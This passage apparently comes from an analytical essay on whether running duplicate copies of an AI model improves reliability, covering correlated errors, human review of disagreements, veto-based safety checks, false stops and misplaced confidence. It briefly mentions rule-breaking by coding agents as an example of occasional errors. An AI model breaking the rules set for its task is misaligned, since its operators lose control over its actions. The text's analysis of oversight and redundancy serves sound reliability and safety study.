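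Lu and colleagues introduce the pattern with a misleading comparison to N-version programming, which relies on the programs being different. Their real-world example is Waymo, an automated car company whose vehicles have redundant braking, steering and position-sensing systems. The example supports duplicating physical equipment, but it is no evidence that duplicating a model corrects its decisions.

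Human review doesn't catch the errors that both copies share, because the reviewer sees only the disagreements. In the mixed model from the section on voting, two copies would disagree on 6.8 percent of cases, and those would go to the reviewer. On another 6.6 percent, both copies would be wrong and the system would accept their answer without review.

The catalogue also contains a pattern that combines different models and requires either a majority vote or unanimous agreement. That is a better starting point for guarding against errors in the model itself, although different models share many errors too.

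### Where copying is the better choice

For hardware faults, copying is usually better than diversity. Comparing the outputs of exact replicas requires no tolerance that could hide small errors, and a copy needs no second development project. Copying also avoids the loss of accuracy that pairing with a weaker system can cause.

Sampled replicas can also help against occasional errors, such as the rule-breaking by coding agents. If the developer's model failed with probability 0.001 on every input, two separate runs would both fail once in a million times, as claimed. But few of the models described earlier had errors spread nearly that evenly across inputs.

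An operator can also follow Airbus's example and run replicas as an extra precaution, without claiming a particular reduction in risk or relaxing other safeguards.

### Costs, including misplaced confidence

Running two full copies doubles the computing for every answer. It also adds a comparator and procedures for handling disagreements, which can fail too, as the F-16 flight tests and Tandem's backup processes showed.

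False stops can do more harm than the added checks prevent. In the earlier example of safety checks with a veto, two extra copies caused more than 900 false stops for every dangerous act they prevented. They would reduce total harm only if a dangerous act did more than about 900 times the harm of a false stop. Gottschalk and colleagues raise a similar concern about cars in which any one of five networks can report a pedestrian. More networks would probably miss fewer pedestrians but report more who aren't there, and braking hard in response to a false report can cause a crash.

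Agreement between copies can also make people too confident. Suppose a model is wrong on 10 percent of yes-or-no questions. If errors were independent, two copies would agree on the right answer 81 percent of the time and on the wrong one 1 percent of the time, so about one agreed answer in 82 would be wrong. If both copies are always wrong on the same questions, they always agree, and one agreed answer in ten is wrong.

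In the second case, the extra copy does no harm until someone relies on it. Suppose 10 percent of the model's answers are wrong and a human reviewer catches half of them, so 5 percent get through. If the operator removes the reviewer because the copies always agree, all 10 percent get through.
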